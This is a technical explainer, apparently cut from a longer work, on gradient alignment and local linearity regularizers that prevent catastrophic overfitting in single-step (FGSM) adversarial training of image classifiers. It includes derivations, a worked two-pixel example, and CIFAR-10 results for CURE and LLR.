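# Gradient alignment and local linearity regularizers for single-step adversarial training

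## Why does single-step adversarial training need a locally linear loss?

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, usually image classifiers, to resist small malicious changes in their inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the network's loss (the error score that training tries to lower), and the network learns from the altered image and its correct label. A good attack needs many passes through the network, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Single-step adversarial training avoids most of that computation by using an attack that takes only one gradient step. However, partway through single-step training, the network can lose all its resistance to stronger attacks within a single epoch (one pass over the training data). Gradient alignment and local linearity regularizers are extra terms in the training loss that aim to prevent this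 collapse by keeping the loss close to a linear function of the input around each training image.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberately chosen change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can be enough. A linear classifier computes the dot product of an image and a vector of weights. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the dot product grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because this growth is proportional to n, even a small ε can change the dot product a lot when an image has thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. One of their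 networks for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way.

The radius of the attack, ε, is the most that any pixel may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image stores them in steps of 1/255, so researchers write radii in those units. The most common choice for small colour photographs is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Adding every allowed perturbation δ to the image gives an ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube of side 2ε centred on the image.

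Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that almost all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the weights of the network and ℓ the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum is small for some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can make the loss large. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is computationally intractable, so in practice every method approximates it.

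### One gradient step or several

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change back into the cube:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta, y;\theta)\big)$$

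PGD-k is the attack with k such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full length from the clean image:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x, y;\theta)$$

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair per weight update, FGSM training needs two, and PGD-k training needs k+1, with k for the attack and one for the update. These counts predict running times fairly well. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed PGD-7 and their one-step attack with the same accelerated code. An epoch took 104.9 seconds with PGD-7 and 25.4 seconds with the one-step attack, a ratio of 4.1, close to the ratio of 4 predicted by the counts of 8 and 2.

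### The assumption inside FGSM

FGSM is the exact answer to a simplified version of the inner problem. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean image and replace the loss by its first-order Taylor approximation:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The limit on δ applies to each pixel separately, so each term of the sum can be maximized independently. The term for pixel i is largest at δ_i = ε sign(g_i), where it equals ε|g_i|. Together, these δ_i form the FGSM perturbation, which raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If the loss is linear inside the cube, no PGD attack can raise it more than FGSM does, however many steps it takes.

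FGSM is exact if no component of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the cube, because then every move towards the FGSM corner raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. This condition is slightly weaker than strict linearity. Logistic regression meets it although its loss is curved, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact there. A deep network isn't guaranteed to meet it, because its input gradient can change direction as the image changes, and the signs at the clean image may then be a poor guide to those at the far corner.

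The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the radius ε grows. For a smooth loss, the first term it omits is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Doubling ε doubles the linear gain but quadruples this term, so a network can be linear enough for FGSM at 2/255 but far too curved for it at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues observed this pattern in 2017. FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at large radii, but at small radii the loss was often linear enough that FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations.

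### Catastrophic overfitting

The 2017 work reported simply that FGSM training failed. Wong and colleagues found that it often produces a reasonably robust network at first, but the network's accuracy against PGD then suddenly drops to 0% over a couple of epochs. They called this catastrophic overfitting because the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on.

The best-known example of such a collapse is in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, using FGSM at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tracked its loss and accuracy on test images. Before the collapse, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23,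 accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A third curve from the same run links the collapse to a loss of local linearity. It tracks gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of it inside the cube. Alignment equals 1 if the two gradients point the same way, as they must for a linear loss, and 0 if they are orthogonal. In this run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time, so the one-step and multi-step attacks now pointed in quite different directions. Alignment was 0.85 at random initialization, so FGSM was a sound attack for the first twenty-odd epochs, until training itself destroyed the local linearity it relied on. The timing does not prove that nonlinearity causes the collapse, but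 the nonlinearity does explain why FGSM no longer solves the inner problem afterwards.

### Why the training loss gives no warning

FGSM training updates the weights using the loss at one point per image, the corner of the cube of allowed perturbations that the attack selects. Training can lower this loss by making the network robust throughout the cube, or by bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at that corner but still high at other points. The training loss is small in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the network is robust.

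Experiments on collapsed networks suggest that the loss bends between the clean image and the full FGSM step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attacked a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at a fixed radius, using FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255. In some collapsed networks, accuracy on FGSM examples exceeds accuracy on clean images. These results fit an earlier observation by Wong and colleagues that the perturbations PGD uses to defeat a collapsed network tend to lie between the clean image and the boundary of the cube, while those it finds against a robust network lie near the boundary. FGSM always takes a full-length step, so it never tests points in between.

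Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how little the training loss changes when robustness collapses. Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network and radius, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between the two consecutive saves that spanned the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so clean accuracy alone would have suggested that training was going well. Pan then evaluated weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole line, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%. The loss therefore had hardly any slope in this direction for gradient descent to follow back to the robust weights.

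The fall is also easy to miss because it is fast. Pan saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the steep part lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. A log with one entry per epoch shows the network only before and after the fall.

### Which attacks reveal the collapse

FGSM accuracy rises during a collapse, so a test of robustness has to use a stronger attack than the one used in training, and a slightly stronger one may not be enough. Pan found that accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% on a network that PGD-10 was breaking. This is gradient masking, where a network appears robust because its gradients misdirect the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist.

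The usual test in this literature is PGD-50-10, which runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points and counts an image as robust only if all ten attempts fail. The many steps let the attack follow a curved loss surface, and the restarts reduce the chance that one bad starting point decides the outcome. But every attempt relies on gradients of the same loss, and those gradients may be uninformative everywhere.

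AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), addresses this by combining four attacks. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein reported that some of these attacks fail dramatically on certain classifiers but that at least one always works well.

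Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack can differ greatly. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions on CIFAR-10. For most of them, accuracy was two to six points lower under AutoAttack than under a 50-step PGD attack. ELLE, one of the local linearity regularizers, reached 47.19% under PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that at least one run collapsed and that PGD largely missed it.

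### Stopping early and adding noise

Early stopping is the remedy that takes the least compute. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy on it fell suddenly. This raised an FGSM run's final accuracy under PGD from 0% to only 38.86% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.18% to 71.14%. Both accuracies were limited because the network had not finished learning. Pan and Yao averaged the weights over training and kept the best checkpoint of each run, but plain FGSM still reached only 37.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging.

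Random noise lets training continue for longer. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS starts from a uniformly random point inside the cube, takes one sign step (usually of 1.25ε) and clips the result back into the cube. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds stronger uniform noise, by default up to 2ε per pixel, then takes a sign step of ε from the noisy image without clipping. Both methods still need only two forward-backward passes per update.

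The random start of FGSM-RS postpones the failure. In a longer CIFAR-10 run in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the failure occurred at about epoch 70 instead of epoch 20. De Jorge and colleagues found that the random start also moves the failure to larger radii. Each entry below is the CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-50-10 of a network that they trained and tested at the same radius, averaged over three runs of 30 epochs.

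| Radius ε | FGSM | FGSM-RS | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.08% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.02% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.22% |

For perturbations up to 6/255, plain FGSM stays within about 2.5 points of PGD-10's robust accuracy while using 2 passes per update instead of 11. At the next perturbation size, it has no robustness left. The size at which robustness collapses depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy fell to 13.61% at 4/255 with FGSM training and to 0.11% at 6/255 with FGSM-RS. Adding a second gradient step doesn't remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, PGD-2 training kept 38.13% robust accuracy at 12/255 but averaged only 9.6% at 16/255.

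### Penalizing nonlinearity directly

If FGSM is a good attack whenever the loss is nearly linear inside the cube, then training could also enforce that condition. The general recipe adds a term to the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y;\,\theta) + \lambda\, R(x, y;\,\theta)\,\big]$$

R measures how far the loss departs from linearity within ε of the image, and the regularization strength λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Curving the loss surface around the FGSM corner still lowers the first term, but it now raises the second. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in the same 2020 paper, uses one minus the gradient alignment as R. Other methods penalize curvature or the error of a linear prediction. Computing R adds work to every update, and PGD-2 training needs only three passes, so a computationally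 heavy penalty can easily cancel the computation saved by using a single step.

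## How is nonlinearity near a training image measured?

Penalizing nonlinearity requires measuring how far the loss near an image departs from a linear function. For a smooth loss, the natural measure is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero if the loss is linear. But a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so H has more than nine million entries per image, too many to compute at every update. Researchers instead compare the loss, or its gradient, at two or three points inside the cube of allowed perturbations. The four comparisons below are the most common, and they can give conflicting results about whether the same loss is nearly linear.

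### A loss with two pixels

An image with only two pixels is enough to show the disagreements. Put the clean image at the origin, set ε = 1, and let the loss (up to a constant) be

$$\ell(\delta) = \delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 + 0.25\,\delta_1^2 - 0.25\,\delta_2^2$$

The gradient at δ is (1 + 0.5δ₁, 0.2 − 0.5δ₂), and H is diagonal with entries 0.5 and −0.5. At the clean image the gradient is g = (1, 0.2). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 1.2. The maximum is 1.29, at (1, 0.4). The loss rises with pixel 1 up to the edge of the cube, but with pixel 2 only up to 0.4 before falling, so FGSM overshoots on pixel 2. The failure is mild, since FGSM still reaches 93% of the maximum.

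### Linearization error

The most direct test is to predict the loss at a perturbed point from the gradient at the clean image and see how wrong the prediction is. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used this error and its maximum over the cube:

$$e(\delta) = \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla\ell(x)\big|, \qquad \gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} e(\delta)$$

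To second order, the error is the size of the quadratic term that the linear approximation omits:

$$e(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\big|\delta^\top H\,\delta\big| = \tfrac12\,\Big|\sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i^\top\delta)^2\Big|$$

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H. Upward curvature (positive λ) and downward curvature (negative λ) can cancel in this sum. In the two-pixel example they cancel completely at the FGSM corner. The error there is 0.25 × |1 − 1| = 0, so the gradient predicts the loss of 1.2 exactly, even though a better attack exists. The worst-case error γ is 0.25, at (±1, 0) and also at (0, ±1).

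The maximum γ limits how much harm nonlinearity can do. Qin and colleagues proved that an allowed perturbation δ changes the loss by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. FGSM maximizes the linear prediction, which is off by at most γ at both the FGSM corner and the true maximum, so FGSM falls short of the maximum loss by at most 2γ. In the example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual shortfall is 0.09.

Finding γ for a real network requires a separate attack that maximizes e(δ). Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to do this on a wide residual network during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They found that γ was on the order of 10 when the training attack had one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 when it had four or more. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so an error of 10 means that the gradient is almost useless for predicting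 the loss elsewhere in the cube.

### Squared gradient difference

If the loss is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore measured how much the gradient changes between two points:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+\delta) - \nabla\ell(x)\|^2 \;\approx\; \|H\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2\,(u_i^\top\delta)^2$$

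The eigenvalues now enter as squares, so upward and downward curvature add up instead of cancelling. At the FGSM corner of the example, the gradient changes from (1, 0.2) to (1.5, −0.3), so the squared difference is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This measure is zero only if δ lies entirely in directions without curvature.

The squared difference also has a simple average over random directions. If the entries of z are independent standard normal variables, the expected value of ‖Hz‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is its squared Frobenius norm. Averaging over enough random directions therefore measures the total curvature without computing H explicitly.

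### Gradient misalignment

Gradient misalignment compares only the directions of the two gradients:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\, \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

Here η is usually a uniformly random point of the cube, as in the alignment curve that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked through a collapse. For a small step, the gradient changes by Hη. The part of Hη that is parallel to g changes only the gradient's length, while the part at right angles to g, written (Hη)⊥, turns it. The angle of the turn is about ‖(Hη)⊥‖ / ‖g‖, and one minus the cosine of a small angle is about half its square, so

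$$1 - \cos \;\approx\; \frac{\|(H\eta)_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2}$$

Teymourian and colleagues proved this expansion for a step in any fixed direction. It holds only for steps over which the gradient changes little. At the FGSM corner of the example, the exact misalignment is 0.077 (a cosine of 0.92), but the expansion gives 0.166 because the gradient grows by half over the step. For a step one tenth as long, the expansion gives 0.0017 and the exact value is 0.0015.

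Misalignment therefore depends on the curvature's direction relative to the gradient. Moving pixel 1 alone to the edge of the cube gives a misalignment of 0.002, and moving pixel 2 alone gives 0.117, although the linearization error is 0.25 in both cases. This distinction is useful for judging FGSM, because curvature along pixel 1 lengthens the gradient without changing any sign, while curvature along pixel 2 flips the sign of a component and causes the overshoot. Curvature parallel to the gradient gives FGSM a wrong step direction only if it is strong enough to reverse the gradient, which makes the cosine negative.

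In trained networks, much of the curvature may be of this parallel kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.43 in a normally trained network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. If that eigenvector accounted for all the curvature, then at a cosine of 0.90 only 19% of the squared gradient change would be at right angles to the gradient and count towards misalignment.

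### Three-point error

The last measure uses no gradients. A linear function takes, at any point of a segment, the value interpolated from the segment's two ends. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, drew two random points x_a and x_b from the cube around the image and a random fraction α between 0 and 1, and compared the loss at the intermediate point x_c = (1−α)x_a + αx_b with the interpolated value:

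$$E = \big|\,\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\,\big|^2$$

To see which curvature this depends on, write v = x_a − x_b and expand both ends around x_c. The ends are x_a = x_c + αv and x_b = x_c − (1−α)v. In the weighted sum, the linear terms are (1−α)α and −α(1−α) times the slope along v, so they cancel. The quadratic terms are (1−α)α²/2 and α(1−α)²/2 times vᵀHv, and they add up to α(1−α)/2 times vᵀHv. To second order, then,

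$$\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b) \;\approx\; -\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\; v^\top H\, v$$

This is the second derivative of the loss along the segment, times a factor that is largest (1/8) at the midpoint and zero at the ends. Like the linearization error, it contains H in a form that allows cancellation. In the example, with α = 0.5 and a segment through the clean image, the squared error is 0 along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Along the axis of pixel 1, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the losses at the ends are −0.75 and 1.25, which interpolate to 0.25. The loss in the middle is 0, so the squared error is 0.0625.

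The table gives all four measures for the two-pixel loss. Entries in the three-point column use the segment from the named point through the clean image to the opposite point, with α = 0.5. The last column gives the factor by which each measure grows when the loss is multiplied by ten.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | Loss × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | × 10 |
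| Squared gradient difference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | × 100 |
| Gradient misalignment | 0.077 | 0.002 | 0.117 | × 1 |
| Squared three-point error | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | × 100 |

### One direction can miss curvature

The zeros in the table are in the direction that FGSM uses. A penalty on the linearization error at the FGSM corner alone would therefore be zero for this loss and would do nothing to straighten it. The three-point error has a similar problem if one end of the segment is fixed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried using the FGSM corner as x_b to save memory, and they constructed a nonlinear loss for which this version's error is always zero. Their loss consists of two linear pieces that meet along a line through the FGSM corner. No segment that ends at the corner crosses from one piece to the other, so the bend between them doesn't affect the error.

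One remedy is to search for the worst direction, as Qin and colleagues did for γ. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, used ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Hv‖. Automatic differentiation can compute Hv without forming H, using computation of the same order as backpropagation, but ten steps for each update bring back much of the computation of a multi-step attack.

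The remedy that takes less compute is to draw a new random direction at every update, so that nonlinearity along any direction can be penalized. In the two-pixel example, averaging the squared three-point error over all x_a, x_b and α gives about 0.0026, which is small but not zero.

Random directions can greatly understate nonlinearity when an image has thousands of pixel values. Suppose that H has a single large eigenvalue λ. A uniformly random point η of the cube then gives ‖Hη‖² = λ²ε²/3 on average, while a corner that lies along the eigenvector gives λ²ε² times the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 9,216 times as much. This case is extreme, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues are large in practice. They therefore measured the gradient change along the sign of the gradient, a direction that earlier work had linked to high curvature.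 Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found a much larger linearization error for FGSM perturbations than for random corners of the same cube.

Even so, a random point can be informative enough. In all their experiments, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradient alignment, which uses a random point, correlated very highly with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which requires a full attack to compute. This is why they used a random point instead of searching for one.

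### Multiplying the loss by ten

Multiplying a loss by 10 doesn't change how well FGSM works. In the example, FGSM still returns (1, 1) and reaches 12 out of a possible 12.9. Misalignment doesn't change either, because the cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. But the linearization error grows tenfold, and the two squared measures grow a hundredfold.

If a penalty depends on the scale of the loss, a value of λ that suits one scale will be too strong or too weak at another, and the scale of the gradients changes during training. A network can also reduce such a penalty by flattening the loss overall, without making it any more linear relative to its slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves warned that small gradients may give a false sense of robustness through gradient masking.

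*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a compromise that divides the curvature by the slope:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|H\|_2}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2 + c}$$

The numerator of C is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and c is a small positive constant. In the example, C is about 0.5/1.02 = 0.49, and it stays at 0.49 if the loss grows tenfold, as long as c is negligible. Unlike the cosine, C includes curvature parallel to the gradient.

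### When the gradient is close to zero

The drawback of scale invariance is that a small gradient can make the misalignment large even if the curvature is tiny, because the expansion of the misalignment has ‖g‖² in its denominator. The cosine is undefined when the gradient is exactly zero.

Dividing the linear terms of the two-pixel loss by 1,000 and the quadratic terms by 100 makes the loss nearly constant, within 0.004 of its value at the clean image. The worst linearization error falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the cosine at the corner (−1, −1) drops from 0.73 to −0.44. By the cosine measure, the loss is now far less linear, even though it is flat for any practical purpose.

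When the true gradient almost vanishes, the gradients computed at the two points may be small, unrelated vectors. Unrelated vectors in 3,072 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the misalignment is typically near 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues observed this in networks that gave almost the same output for every image. The misalignment went to 1, while the three-point error went to 0, which is the correct value because a constant function is linear.

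Useful networks also have small gradients at images they classify with great confidence. Pan noted that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the correct class's score rises further above the others. A constant in the denominator, like c above, keeps the measure finite at these images, but the measure then depends on scale again wherever the gradient is about as small as the constant.

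### Why the Hessian says little about a ReLU network

The expansions so far assume a smooth loss, but most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. The kinks divide the space of images into regions. Within each region, the same units are active and the logits (the class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) are exactly linear in the pixels. The Hessian of the logits is therefore zero inside each region and undefined on the boundaries, which have zero volume.

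The cross-entropy loss still curves within a region, because the softmax and the logarithm are not linear. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives a closed formula for this curvature:

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

Here p is the vector of class probabilities and W contains the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. The matrix in brackets goes to zero as one probability approaches 1, so for a confident prediction the loss can have almost no curvature at the image either. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) points out that the rank of H is at most the number of classes, so for CIFAR-10 at most ten of its 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero.

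*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that this Hessian also has no negative eigenvalues, so inside a region the loss can bend only upwards. But in the two-pixel example, FGSM overshoots because the loss bends downwards along pixel 2. In a ReLU network, a downward bend can come only from the kinks, which the Hessian at a point does not capture. Penalizing the exact Hessian would therefore miss the nonlinearity that causes the overshoot.

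Comparisons over a finite distance don't have this problem. Suppose pixel 2's part of the loss has a kink instead of a curve, rising with slope 0.2 up to δ₂ = 0.4 and then falling with slope 0.3. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. But its slopes at 0 and 1 are still 0.2 and −0.3, as in the smooth version, so the cosine and the squared gradient difference at the FGSM corner are still 0.92 and 0.5. The linearization error at (0, 1) is 0.30, because the gradient predicts a loss of 0.20 and the actual loss is −0.10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave this as a reason to compare gradients a fixed distance apart instead of taking the limit as the distance goes to zero.

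Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out how kinks lower the cosine in a very small network with one convolutional filter. The filter looks at separate patches of the image, and a ReLU switches each patch on or off. If all patches have equal weight, the cosine between the gradients at x and x+η is

$$\cos = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where A is the set of patches that are on at x and B the set that are on at x+η. Suppose that 4 of 100 patches are on at the clean image, and that noise switches on 46 more. The cosine is then 4/√(4 × 50) = 0.28, although every piece of the network is linear. Something similar happened when they trained a network with four filters using FGSM at 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and gradient alignment was 0.08. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment to 0.71.

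The second-order approximation remains a fair guide to ReLU networks over distances that cross many kinks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set varying fractions of the entries to zero in perturbations whose largest pixel change was 8/255. In both a normally trained and a PGD-trained ResNet-18, the linearization error depended strongly on the Euclidean length of the remaining perturbation, as it would for a smooth loss. Qin and colleagues avoided kinks by replacing ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ).

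### The measures during a collapse

The choice of measure makes little difference when researchers record it once per epoch. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tracked an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and both the misalignment and the three-point error jumped when accuracy under PGD-20 fell.

Teymourian and colleagues compared several measures batch by batch in an FGSM run and found that they reacted at different times. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The three-point error reacted later than the alignment. PertAlign, the group's own variant of the cosine, gave a signal as early as gradient alignment did. It compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Backpropagation for the weight update already produces nearly all of the second gradient, so PertAlign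 adds almost no computation.

In three FGSM runs, Pan tracked a related cosine, the one between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. It declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, less than one epoch, before robustness fell.

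## Can a linearity or curvature penalty replace adversarial training?

The first penalties on nonlinearity date from 2018 and 2019, before researchers had named catastrophic overfitting. They were meant to replace adversarial training. The network would train only on clean images, and a penalty on the shape of the loss around each image would make it robust.

### Adversarial training lowers curvature

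Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined how adversarial training changes a network. They fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, were much smaller after fine-tuning.

The gap between the network's accuracy under single-step and 20-step attacks narrowed accordingly. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20.

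Low curvature might still be a side effect of robustness and not its cause. To see how curvature could matter, the group analysed a loss that is exactly quadratic near an image. Let g be its gradient at the image, let ν be the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (assumed positive), and suppose that the network misclassifies the image once the loss has risen by c. Any perturbation r that raises the loss this much has a Euclidean length of at least

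$$\|r\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, this guaranteed distance is 0.5 when ν = 4 and rises to 1 as ν approaches zero. Lower curvature therefore makes the network harder to attack if everything else stays the same. The distance also depends on the gradient's length. Without curvature, the distance is c/‖g‖, so making the gradient ten times as long reduces it from 1 to 0.1.

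### CURE

The group then tested whether lowering the curvature directly would make a network robust. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), penalizes the squared gradient difference in one direction per image. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the clean image x.
2. Take its sign and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz, where h is a fixed step length.
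4. Update the weights to lower the clean loss plus the penalty:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

For small h, the difference between the gradients is approximately hHz, so the penalty measures curvature along z. CURE uses the same direction z as FGSM, but it discourages the gradient from changing along z instead of training on the loss at the perturbed point. Although CURE penalizes a single direction, the total curvature, which the group estimated from 100 random directions, also fell during training.

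The networks completed normal training, then trained with CURE for 20 epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and test | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

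The figures for adversarial training come from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it shows that a curvature penalty can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training, which supports the idea that low curvature is a cause of robustness. The remaining gap was 7.4 points for the smaller network and 4.4 for the larger one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested it might come from higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or from poorly tuned settings. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% under PGD-10, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

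They also checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Their practical argument for CURE was that it saves computation. The penalty takes two backward passes per update, while they estimated that a strong attack takes around ten.

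### LLR

Qin and colleagues built their local linearity regularizer (LLR) on their bound for the change in the loss, |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. If the slope term and the worst linearization error γ are both small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much, so LLR penalizes both:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma + \mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linearization error is largest. To find it, LLR starts from a random point in the cube and takes several gradient steps that increase the linearization error, clipping the result back into the cube. The search resembles a PGD attack, except that it maximizes the linearization error instead of the loss, so the two may find different points.

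On CIFAR-10, the group retrained the competing methods with the same network, a 28-layer wide ResNet with softplus activations. They tested each network at 8/255 with two attacks, each with 200 steps and 20 random starts. The untargeted attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The multi-targeted attack is stronger because it tries every wrong class in turn.

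| Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
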